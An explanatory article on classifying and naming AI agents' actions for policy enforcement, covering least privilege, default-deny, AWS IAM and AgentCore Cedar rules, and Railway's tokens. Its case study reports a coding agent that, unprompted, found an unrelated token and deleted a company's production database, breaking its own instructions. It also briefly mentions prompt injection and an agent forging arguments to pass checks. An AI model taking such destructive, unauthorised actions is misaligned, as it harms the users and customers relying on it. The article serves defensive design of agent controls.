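# Action taxonomies for AI agents: how to scope, name and classify what an agent can do

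## What an agent's actions are and why rules need names for them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let its output change things outside the conversation. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send email" or "run a shell command". Each use of a tool is a tool call, and its arguments are the specific values passed to the function, such as a recipient and a message. Another program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that the sequence of calls emerges as the model reads retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents, rather than being fixed in advance, and that any of this text may come from a stranger. Prompt injection is text planted in these sources to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

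Anyone can list a conventional service's operations by reading its code, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, but an agent chooses its operations while it runs and composes the arguments itself. Operators therefore place a check between the model and its tools. The check applies a policy, a set of rules for whether to allow each tool call, deny it or ask a person to approve it. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime with such a check built in and defines the decision as a function of the tool, the arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force.

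Rules of this kind apply to actions. An action is a kind of tool call that a rule can refer to by name, and one tool may offer several. The list of all actions open to an agent is its action inventory. The scheme that divides, names and groups them is an action taxonomy. Granularity is how finely the inventory is divided, whether by tool, by operation, or by operation and arguments. Actions that receive the same treatment, such as "runs freely" or "needs approval", form a risk class.

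Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy service that intercepts an agent's calls before they reach a tool and has been generally available since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In an AWS example, an agent asks for a 450-dollar refund on order 12345. The service turns the call into a principal (the user behind the request), an action (`RefundTool__process_refund`), a resource (the gateway the call passes through) and a context (the order number and the amount). A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits that action only for a user named John and only below 500 dollars. The written requirement above the rule says "$500 or less", so the rule does not permit a refund of exactly 500 dollars even though the requirement allows it.

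### Why rules presuppose names

The condition on the amount can't apply to anything unless the rule names the action. AWS builds this requirement into its product, which receives tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that servers use to offer tools to agents. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes one named action in an automatically generated schema. Every policy must validate against that schema, so an operator cannot write a valid rule about an action outside it.

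Human approval also depends on named actions. In the agent framework described in LangChain's *Human in the loop*, a call pauses for review if its tool is on a list the developer wrote, and the developer can add a test on the arguments. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes agents that act by writing code; the system scans the code for tools that match an approval rule and stops if it finds one. In both designs, a dangerous call goes ahead without review if nobody listed the tool's name. Prohibitions depend on names too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts what a bank's agent might do into twelve classes, from reading records to creating further agents, and gives each agent a permitted set and an explicit prohibited set. A rule against regulatory filings is enforceable there because regulatory filing is one of the twelve classes.

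Logs need named actions too, even when a system stores the raw text of every call. The audit record in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) holds the call's input, the result of every rule and the version of the policy. But an auditor who wants to know how many refunds an agent issued last month must first decide which calls were refunds, and so ends up building the inventory after the fact. An action's definition may also change after a record refers to it, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of a definition and tie each record to the version in force at the time.

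Consent depends on names most of all, because a user who approves a named action approves everything the name covers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a prompt listing the recipients and the attachment is a stronger confirmation than "continue?". Products also differ in how long an approval lasts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approvals per tool call, per plan and per session, with session approvals including options such as "always allow". When applied to a whole tool, that option covers every later call to the tool, and *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) warns that tired users grant more this way than they meant to. Separate organisations also need common names, which is why *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls for a shared vocabulary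 of agent tools.

### Coverage, granularity and the content of names

Whoever builds an inventory has to settle what it covers, how finely it divides, and what its names describe.

An inventory of an agent's actions should include reads as well as the calls that change something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts any request by the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit. Reads matter because they can be part of a leak. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a sensitive document and then messages an outsider, with each step permitted by itself. An inventory can also go out of date, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any new release of its code. Surapani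 and colleagues would therefore require fresh approval whenever the set of tools changes.

An action's name can describe a mechanism or an effect. "POST request" names a mechanism, a standard way for a program to submit data to a web server. The same kind of request can refund a customer, publish a comment or run a search. "Refund customer" names an effect, and it stays correct whether the money moves through a web request, a database entry or a click on a button. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) makes this distinction: "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." Its example is a permission on `mail.send`, which does not determine which mail goes out.

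A mechanism name can be too broad, as with POST, and it can also miss actions the rule is meant to cover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a rule that requires approval "to send external email". An agent can achieve the same effect through an action the rule does not name, such as sending a calendar invitation with a document pasted into it. The paper proposes tying approval to a capability, so that any action with that effect requires approval.

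Rules that name effects also transfer better between environments than rules that name tools. *SecureGARD* (2026) notes that tools with different names and argument formats often perform equivalent operations, so rules written for the tools in one environment do not carry over to another. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) makes the same point with a calendar and a shop: a policy stated in terms of effects is identical for both and can extend to tools the agent has not used before, provided the model's input includes the effect label.

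Mechanism names have the advantage of requiring no interpretation. AWS, for example, generates its action names from the list of tools. Effect names require a person or a model to judge what each tool does, and that judgement can be wrong or go stale. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that tools can change behaviour without changing their signature, and their proof that checking effects is sound assumes that the descriptions of those effects are true. MCP lets servers attach optional hints about effects, but someone still has to decide whether to believe them.

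### Levels of least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. Computer security has had this principle since the 1970s, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, including those its current task doesn't need. An operator can apply the principle at any of five levels: the tool inventory, the invocation, the arguments, the returned data and delegation to other agents.

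For example, an operator can restrict a mail agent at the level of the tool inventory by removing the sending tool, so that the model never sees it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and proposes exposing risky ones only when a task requires them. At the level of invocation, the tool is present, and a check decides whether the agent may use it now. At the level of arguments, the check examines the recipient and the attachment. Oswal and Cadeddu think most real questions arise at this level, since a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments service doesn't determine which payments it may make. *ToolMinimize* (2026) also works at this level, rewriting calls so that they expose less private information.

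Limits on returned data restrict what an agent gets back, such as one email thread instead of the whole mailbox. Limits on delegation restrict what a second agent inherits. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent asked only to retrieve and summarise should not receive permission to write. Limiting each agent separately does not limit the task as a whole. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two in total.

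These levels need different kinds of names in the inventory. Tool names are enough for hiding a tool or gating its use. Limits on arguments need names that distinguish recipients or amounts, and limits on returned data need names for kinds of data. Delegation needs names that keep the same meaning across agents' policies. Many credentials are not specific enough for these controls. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers, and an ordinary scope such as `email.send` specifies neither a recipient nor a task. A token broader than its task was also involved when an agent deleted the PocketOS database.

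### How fine is fine enough

The test proposed here, which is not taken from the literature, is that a naming is fine enough for a given policy if any two calls with the same name should get the same decision. Let *n(c)* be the name of a call *c* and *d(c)* the decision the operator wants for it. The naming passes if *n(c) = n(c′)* always implies *d(c) = d(c′)*.

An agent might send 100 emails in a week, 90 to colleagues and 10 to people outside the company. Its operator wants internal email to go out freely and a person to review external email. If the inventory has only one name, "send email", the operator can set it to "ask", and a person must approve all 100, or set it to "allow", and nobody reviews the 10 external ones. If the inventory has separate names, "send internal email" and "send external email", the operator can allow the first and set the second to "ask", so a person reviews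 only the 10 external emails. Splitting external email further, into email to customers and email to strangers, would help only if the operator wanted to treat them differently.

The 90 pointless approvals waste time, and people who face too many prompts also tend to grant too much. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, draws this pattern from older permission systems. Several of the commercial agents relied on frequent prompts, and the survey found no way to approve an action in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode.

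Real tools fail the test in the same way "send email" does. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) reports that coding agents on its scientific computing platform may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, where an unapproved write could alter the agent's own permission settings. The correct decision for "write file" therefore depends on the directory. The effect table in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) treats reversibility and privilege as fixed properties of each tool, but the reach of `send_email` depends on the recipient, so the same tool can have two levels of severity.

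The test sets only a lower bound on how finely an inventory must divide actions. An inventory that gave every call its own name would pass but be useless. A policy with three possible decisions never strictly needs more than three names, such as "runs freely", "needs approval" and "forbidden". But these are risk classes, which would tell an auditor almost nothing about what the agent did, and the operator would have to redraw them whenever the policy changed. An inventory that serves several policies has to be fine enough for all of them.

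Some decisions depend on more than the name of a single call. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) includes a rule that allows at most three calls a minute, so a fourth call within that minute is refused even if its arguments are identical to the third's. Likewise, an email that is harmless at one time can be a leak if the agent has just read a confidential file. Such policies must check the history of the run as well as the call's name, and even a quota needs a name for what it counts.

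### What each extra name costs

Someone has to define every name, keep it current and explain it to whoever approves calls under it. "External", for example, is unclear when the agent writes to a contractor with a company address or to a mailing list with outside subscribers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a trade-off in approval systems that classify actions by reversibility and impact, where a classification that is too coarse blocks safe actions and one that is too fine makes the classifier a burden to maintain.

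The most direct evidence on whether people can use such names comes from Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about (67%), compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The study compared whole designs, so the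 names may not be the cause, but clear names did not make people stricter about the actions they still had to judge.

Attaching such names to tools is error-prone as well. Yan had a language model assign effect labels to tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 unseen tools, chosen to include hard cases, the model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69% of the tools. In a simulation of "never" rules over all 120 labelled tools, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. The model labelled whole tools without using the arguments of any call, so it could not have distinguished an internal email from an external one.

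### What happens to an action without a name

Even with a careful inventory, an agent will at some point make a call that matches nothing in it. The policy's default rule then determines what happens. Under default-allow, the call runs. The engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) tries its rules in turn and permits the action if none matches. Under default-deny, the call fails, as it does in AWS and in the design in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026). There are also intermediate settings. *Parallax* (2026), for example, passes unmatched actions to a further automated check.

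With default-allow, the inventory lists actions known to be dangerous, and an omission tends to go unnoticed because the call succeeds. With default-deny, it lists actions known to be permitted, so an omission stops legitimate work and somebody complains. The main argument for default-deny is that omissions are easier to notice, and the main argument against it is that they stop legitimate work.

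Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a vendor ships a fixed list of actions with no entry for refunds, an agent that issues refunds is "ungovernable" until the next release. In their system, customers write their own action names. The system refuses any unknown action, records it and shows it to an operator, who can then define it. The record keeps one row per type of action, because a refused agent retries and would otherwise flood the table. It stores the names of the arguments but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The system runs in private pilots, and the paper reports no measured results.

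Yan's experiment accidentally illustrates default-allow. Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. They account for five of the roughly seven prompts that the standing rules saved, so most of the saving came from the default rather than the rules people wrote. The default did no harm because all seven overreaching actions happened to fall into a category, which isn't guaranteed with a real agent.

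Default-deny also has a blind spot, because it applies only to calls without a name. If the policy permits "send email", all 10 external emails match a permitted action and the default never applies. The problem is worst with open-ended tools, whose possible effects nobody can list in advance. A policy that permits "run a shell command" allows nearly everything the agent's account can do on that machine, whatever the default is.

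## The PocketOS database deletion and Railway's tokens

PocketOS is a startup whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), an AI coding agent deleted the startup's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It could run shell commands and needed only one to delete the database.

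*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the following day, is the fullest account. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database, at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. Railway's API, its interface for programs, required a token, a string that a program sends in place of a password. The agent searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request. The API did not require confirmation. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

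The backups seemed to have been deleted too. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup. Railway did recover the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing this.

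Railway published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway agrees with Crane about the request, the token on a local machine and the production volume. It disagrees about the backups, which it says only looked unavailable in the dashboard because the deletion had cascaded to them. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. So the customer could not undo the deletion, but Railway's staff could. Crane is the only first-hand public source for the agent's instructions and its steps before the request. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

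### Two accounts of one token

Crane says PocketOS created the token only to add and remove custom domains (a customer's own web addresses) with Railway's command-line program. The screen showed no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Crane calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has full power over the account, and says customers can't limit a token by operation, environment or resource.

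Abdelwahab answers that Railway had four kinds of credential, that this token was the broadest kind, and that "the right scope existed". Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Distinguishing two kinds of limit on a credential helps test the two accounts. A limit by resource restricts which things the credential works on, such as one project, while a limit by operation restricts what it may do to them, such as adding a domain but not deleting a volume. The table is based on Railway's *Public API* and *Scopes & User Consent*.

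| Credential | Where it works | What it may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Anything the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace | No separate limit by operation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | No separate limit by operation |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user selects | What a viewer, member or admin may do, depending on the approved scope |

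Crane is wrong about environments and resources, since a project token works in only one environment, but is right about operations for the three ordinary tokens. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to admin access.

Railway's claim that the right scope existed is harder to accept. A project token for the staging environment would have stopped the deletion, because the production volume lay outside that environment. Neither account identifies the environment the custom domains belonged to, but companies mostly need them for live sites, so this token probably had to manage domains in production. If so, a project token would have had to cover production too. Railway's description of project tokens doesn't exclude any operation there, so the best ordinary token available would still have permitted the deletion.

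That leaves OAuth, a standard way for a user to let an application act on their behalf. Railway (2026) introduced it in January, three months before the incident, so that users would no longer have to paste API keys into other companies' platforms. Its scopes restrict operations, but mostly in bundles that match Railway's roles for people. In mid-2026 a customer, brezzy1337, complained in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that a token could create services but not delete them, and asked Railway for tokens with a list of permitted operations. A Railway employee replied that the customer's token must be an OAuth token, which needs an admin scope for deletions, whereas personal tokens "bypass that check entirely". The restriction the customer reported as a fault is roughly the protection PocketOS lacked.

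OAuth would have been an awkward fit for a script that manages domains. Railway built it for third-party apps, and its access tokens expire after an hour, according to Railway's guide for agents. It also isn't narrow by default. Version 5.6.1 of Railway's command-line program requests admin scopes for both workspaces and projects at login, according to its source code. Railway explains in *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation* that no OAuth token, whatever its scope, can create a project token, which would outlive the user's consent. The API can therefore block a specific operation, but customers can't set such limits on their own tokens.

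PocketOS could, in principle, have limited the token indirectly by setting up a second user with a lower role and creating the token from that account. An account token can do no more than its owner can, and Railway lets an Editor on a project deploy and change settings but not delete services. Few people would think to set up a second user when they only want to add a domain.

Other hosts offer permissions for individual operations. DigitalOcean (2024) replaced a choice between read access and full access with custom scopes for particular operations, such as creating a virtual server or updating a firewall. Cloudflare (2026) has a permission that lets a token end users' sessions without also letting it change the organisation's settings, and AWS names its permissions by operation.

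### One name for two deletions

Railway accepted the request because of the token. A separate problem was that the API operation, `volumeDelete`, deleted volumes immediately, which a customer used to the dashboard would not have expected. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later, and the person could cancel it. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts had always relied on the API to carry out authenticated requests.

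"Delete a volume" therefore named two actions with different risks. An operator willing to let an agent delete volumes reversibly, but not permanently without a person's approval, would have needed two names, such as "schedule volume deletion" and "delete volume immediately". An operator who knew the action only from the dashboard would have classed it as reversible, but that would have been wrong for the route an agent with a shell is likely to take.

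Railway removed the difference instead of marking it with a second name. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that customers now have 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting backups. This is arguably better than a second name because it protects customers who have never written a policy, but someone still has to notice the deletion in time. That would not have been a problem at PocketOS, where Crane was publicly messaging Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

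### Tokens since the incident

Abdelwahab also wrote that "Tokens should have scopes that match the task" and promised another look at how customers choose them. By 5 December 2026 the choice had not changed. Railway's documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, which differ in where they work, with OAuth as the alternative for apps. The titles in Railway's *Changelog* up to mid-November include "Workspace token management", but none refers to tokens limited by operation. Customers had an occasion to choose again on 21 October, when Railway invalidated every user session and token after a separate attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026, *Incident Report*).

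In August a customer, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The incident seemed to call for exactly this kind of token. In the accepted answer, another user said that Railway had none and suggested using Railway's MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, though PocketOS already had written instructions when its database was deleted.

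### What an inventory would have prevented

Railway had defined a set of tools for agents before the incident. Its first MCP server, from 2025, left out deletion tools to prevent accidental data loss, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers. The later remote server shipped with seven tools, as De Arkland of Railway describes, and Railway marked one of them as destructive so that the client would ask for approval. By September Anthropic listed 16 tools for Railway's connector, and the only one with "delete" in its name removes feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off. Agents can also reach actions outside this list through `railway-agent`, a tool that passes requests to Railway's own agent, whose destructive actions need explicit confirmation.

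Abdelwahab's claim that with these predefined tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" can be true only of calls that go through the server. The PocketOS agent never used the server and didn't need to, since it had a shell, a token and the API's address.

An action inventory inside Cursor would have had to be very fine-grained to help. At the tool level, the agent ran a shell command, which coding agents do routinely. That command sent a web request to Railway, whose API receives every operation at the same address, so only the contents of a request distinguish reading the user's name from deleting a volume. A rule would have had to recognise the deletion in those contents and ask a person about it. Crane quotes Cursor's promise, in its documentation, of guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but the public accounts don't establish why none stopped this one.

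An inventory enforced by Railway would have worked much better. If the token had permitted only "add domain" and "remove domain", Railway would have refused the deletion no matter who held the token or how they had found it. The strongest argument for limiting credentials by operation is that the limit stays with the credential, so it works even if nobody foresees that an agent will find and use the credential.

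A limit by operation would still have allowed the deletion if the agent had found a token belonging to a cleanup script whose job was to delete volumes. In that case, only a limit by resource or a way to undo the deletion would have helped, so careful customers need limits by both operation and resource.

PocketOS could also have made its own inventory of what the agent could do. That inventory would have had to start from what the agent could reach, which includes the files it could read, the credentials in those files and every operation those credentials permitted. A list of the tools and credentials given to the agent would have left out deleting volumes, because nobody had assigned it the Railway token. Anthropic's own records contain similar behaviour by coding agents, so the precaution isn't far-fetched. It would probably have been enough to prevent the deletion, as Crane says PocketOS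 would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. But PocketOS would have needed to know more about Railway's tokens than the token page made clear, as Railway itself admits.

The written instructions were a weak safeguard. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was working under. A model writes such an explanation after the fact, so it is poor evidence of what caused the behaviour. The explanation does quote one of the rules, which forbids destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule, taken literally, did not cover deleting a Railway volume. It restricted one mechanism, and the agent did far more damage through another. Crane reasonably reads the rule as covering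 the deletion anyway. A rule against destroying data by any means would have been clearer, but the model could still have ignored it, and Railway would have carried out the request either way.

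## Amazon Web Services: a name for every operation

Railway's customers could not limit an ordinary token to adding a domain, but AWS customers can set this kind of limit because AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), has a separate name for almost every operation in its cloud. Each name joins a service to an operation, so `s3:DeleteObject` is the permission to delete a file from S3, AWS's storage service, and `s3:GetObject` is the permission to read one. A policy statement combines these names with an effect (allow or deny), a principal (the user or program it applies to) and the resources it covers. A customer can let a backup script add files to one bucket (a container of files in S3) and do nothing else.

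AWS's action names don't match its API operations exactly. AWS explains in its Service Authorization Reference, the official list of actions, that some actions correspond to no API operation. One API operation can also have two action names. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives the example of reading a file from S3, which normally takes `s3:GetObject` but takes `s3:GetObjectVersion` if the arguments specify a version. AWS presumably named this case separately because old versions can hold data that someone has since removed.

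An operation may also need permissions besides the one named after it. The Reference lists these as "dependent actions", but they don't apply in every scenario, so the customer has to work out which ones are needed. DigitalOcean, whose scopes combine a resource with a verb, specifies the additional scopes in advance. According to its *app:delete* page, a token with that scope must also have `app:read`, `regions:read`, `sizes:read` and `actions:read`. This makes it harder to create a token that fails halfway through a job, but it can also give the token slightly more access than the job needs. A token that can delete apps must also be able to view them, and `actions:read` also shows events affecting resources shared by the whole team.

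The best counts of AWS's actions are unofficial and date from spring 2025. The *AWS IAM Tracker* from ecosyste.ms lists 18,883 actions across 424 services, and the *AWS IAM Data Dashboard* gives a similar total. Security Boulevard's *Amazon Web Services Identity and Access Management by the Numbers* counted almost 8,000 in November 2020. AWS adds actions so often that the security company Sonrai reviews the new ones every month, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

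### Five access levels

Reviewing 18,000 names one at a time is impractical, so AWS assigns each action one of five access levels. The definitions and examples below come from AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries*, and the counts come from Security Boulevard.

| Access level | What the action does | Example | Actions in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Shows which resources exist, but not their contents | `s3:ListBucket` | 1,411 |
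| Read | Reads contents or attributes | `s3:GetObject` | 1,986 |
| Tagging | Changes only the labels on a resource | `iam:TagRole` | 311 |
| Write | Creates, changes or deletes resources | `s3:DeleteBucket` | 3,952 |
| Permissions management | Controls who has access | `s3:PutBucketPolicy` | 299 |

These levels describe effects, so they are more useful than service names for assessing risk, but they are still coarse. Write includes both adding a file and deleting a bucket, so an operator who wants an agent to create things but never delete them can't use this level to enforce that. Read covers a bucket's location as well as the contents of its files. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recall that in December 2021 AWS accidentally added `s3:GetObject` to a policy for its own support service, which AWS had meant to limit to metadata. A reviewer who looked only at access levels could easily have missed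 the mistake.

Permissions management needs its own level because these actions, unlike ordinary writes, can expand what the caller is allowed to do next. For example, an agent might be allowed only to list a bucket's files and change its access policy with `s3:PutBucketPolicy`. It can't read any of the files at first, but it can rewrite the policy to give itself read and delete access, unless another rule prevents this. An inventory that contains such an action therefore understates what the agent can do unless it also includes everything the agent could grant itself. An operator who judged actions only by their immediate damage would rate `s3:PutBucketPolicy` as mild, since it destroys nothing.

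AWS advises customers to restrict or monitor policies that include this level. The advice is easy to follow because the dashboard shows only 316 actions at this level, under 2% of the total, compared with 10,117 at the Write level. An operator could require a person's approval for all 316 without causing many prompts.

However, the level does not include every action that can widen access. AWS leaves out network controls such as security groups, which act as firewalls for virtual servers. Sonrai Security's *Jan Recap* (2026) lists new permissions that can reroute traffic, weaken filtering and extend network reach, and the company argues that privilege increasingly lies in such configuration. Sonrai has a commercial interest in this argument, but opening a firewall can indeed give outsiders access without changing any identity's permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also count `sts:AssumeRole`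 as a route to greater privilege, which lets a caller take on a role whose permissions may be broader than the caller's own.

### Wildcards

AWS also lets customers write patterns instead of names. `dynamodb:Get*` covers every action in the DynamoDB database service that begins with "Get", `s3:*` covers every S3 action, and `*` alone covers every action in every service. AWS matches the pattern against each request, so `s3:*` also covers operations that AWS adds after the customer writes the rule. A customer who wrote `*` in November 2020 granted about 8,000 actions. By May 2025, the same unedited policy granted more than twice as many.

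Default-deny normally blocks a new operation until somebody explicitly allows it, but a wildcard removes that protection. A policy that allows `s3:*` permits every new S3 operation from its first day. The inventory still lists the operation under its own name, but the policy no longer distinguishes it from the others.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured how much difference this makes in 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their tool, PrivLess, finds the calls to AWS in the source code, works out which permissions those calls need and compares them with the permissions the developer granted. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their action names averaged 2,878 permissions, and the other 605 averaged about 15. Across all 789, developers had granted 538,390 permissions where the code needed 1,896.

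That total makes the problem look more uniform than it is, because the applications with wildcards account for about 98% of the permissions granted. The medians, nine permissions granted and one needed, better describe an ordinary application. The estimates of need may also be somewhat low, since PrivLess misses calls that go through some third-party libraries. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested reduced policies on a few of the applications in an AWS emulator. There, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and the paper attributes only one failure to a missing permission.

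Wildcards are even more common in the list of resources. Of the 789 applications, 630 used one there, and 354 of those let an action apply to any resource in the account. A precise action name does little to limit access in that case, since `s3:GetObject` on every resource lets a function read every file the company keeps in S3. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the exposure of more than 700 buckets in the data breach at the bank Capital One to this pattern.

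### From cloud operations to agent tools

AWS applies the same method to agents in the policy service introduced earlier, which is part of its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Each tool connects to the service's gateway through what AWS calls a target, and an action's name joins the target to the tool, much as IAM joins a service to an operation. For example, the action for the tool `process_refund` on the target `RefundTarget` is named `RefundTarget___process_refund`. According to AWS, every tool's action also belongs to a parent group called `CallTool`. A rule that permitted the whole group would work like a wildcard and cover tools the operator connected later.

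Operators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each rule permits or forbids requests, and can set conditions on their principal, action, resource and context. Conditions on the principal can use facts from the login token, such as a customer's tier. The context holds the request's arguments and the current time. The resource is always the gateway, so to write an AgentCore rule about a particular order or customer, the operator has to identify it by the arguments, whereas an IAM rule can name a particular bucket.

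AgentCore allows a request if and only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. With no rules, AgentCore denies every request, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* states.

Because prohibitions override permissions, a security team can set a limit that nobody else's permit rule can widen. A prohibition can also cancel a permission by accident. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one rule permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund for gold customers. AWS can detect this conflict before the rules take effect, because Cedar is simple enough for software to translate into logical formulas. The same analysis finds rules that allow everything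 or can never apply, but it can't detect that an operator chose the wrong limit, such as one that should have been 200 dollars.

The gateway's inventory doesn't cover everything an agent can do. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* states that the policy applies only to MCP tools. MCP servers can also offer prompts and resources, such as documents, and the gateway always lets these through. An operator who needs to control what an agent reads should therefore offer the data through a tool. Calls that don't pass through the gateway aren't checked either, so an agent with a shell and a stray token could do what the PocketOS agent did.

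### One refund rule and three calls

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses the example of a refund tool with a single argument, `amount`, in whole dollars. The only rule permits any principal to call `RefundTarget___process_refund` on one gateway if `context.input.amount < 1000`. AWS tries calls for 500 and 2,000 dollars. The rule permits only the first, and it would not permit a call for exactly 1,000 dollars.

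| Refund requested | Does the permit rule match? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | Yes, because 500 is less than 1,000 | Allow |
| $1,000 | No, because 1,000 is not less than 1,000 | Deny |
| $2,000 | No, because 2,000 is not less than 1,000 | Deny |

AgentCore denies the refund of 2,000 dollars only because no rule permits it, so a later rule could remove the limit by mistake. Suppose a colleague adds a rule meant to let managers refund less than 5,000 dollars, but forgets to restrict it to managers. AgentCore would then let anyone refund 2,000 dollars. A rule forbidding refunds of 1,000 dollars or more would prevent this, although it would have to exempt managers explicitly. The original rule also permits negative amounts, which the tool's description doesn't exclude, so the tool itself should reject them.

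The name `process_refund` is too coarse by the test proposed earlier, because calls for 500 and 2,000 dollars share it but should get different decisions. Adding a condition on the amount is better than splitting the tool into one for small refunds and one for large ones. With a condition, the operator can change the limit by editing a number and can set different limits for different users, and an auditor can find every refund under one name. With two tools, each change to the limits would require new code, and the small-refund tool would have to refuse large amounts by itself.

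A condition on an argument works only if the argument reliably determines what happens. The refund tool pays the amount it receives, so an agent that understates the amount also pays out less. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the arguments, which the model fills in. An agent could pass this check by supplying a later order date, unless the tool looked up the real one. The customer's tier doesn't have this weakness because it comes from the login token, which the model can't alter.

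A new action name is better when the arguments don't reveal the difference, as with Railway's two ways of deleting a volume. It also helps when two actions differ in kind, because people can understand and approve a kind of action more easily than a condition. For example, refunding a purchase and sending money to a new bank account should probably have separate names, even if one payment tool can do both.

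Finer names and per-call limits don't restrict repeated calls. An agent can issue ten 900-dollar refunds, each within the rule, for a total of 9,000 dollars. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. AWS has since addressed part of this problem with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Operators now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, and existing Cedar rules remain valid.

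According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, an operator can use Dogwood to keep a running total below a threshold or require an approval before an action. These rules are evaluated against the history of one session, so an operator would have to enforce a limit on refunds across many sessions elsewhere, for example in the refund service.

### Thousands of names and the few that matter

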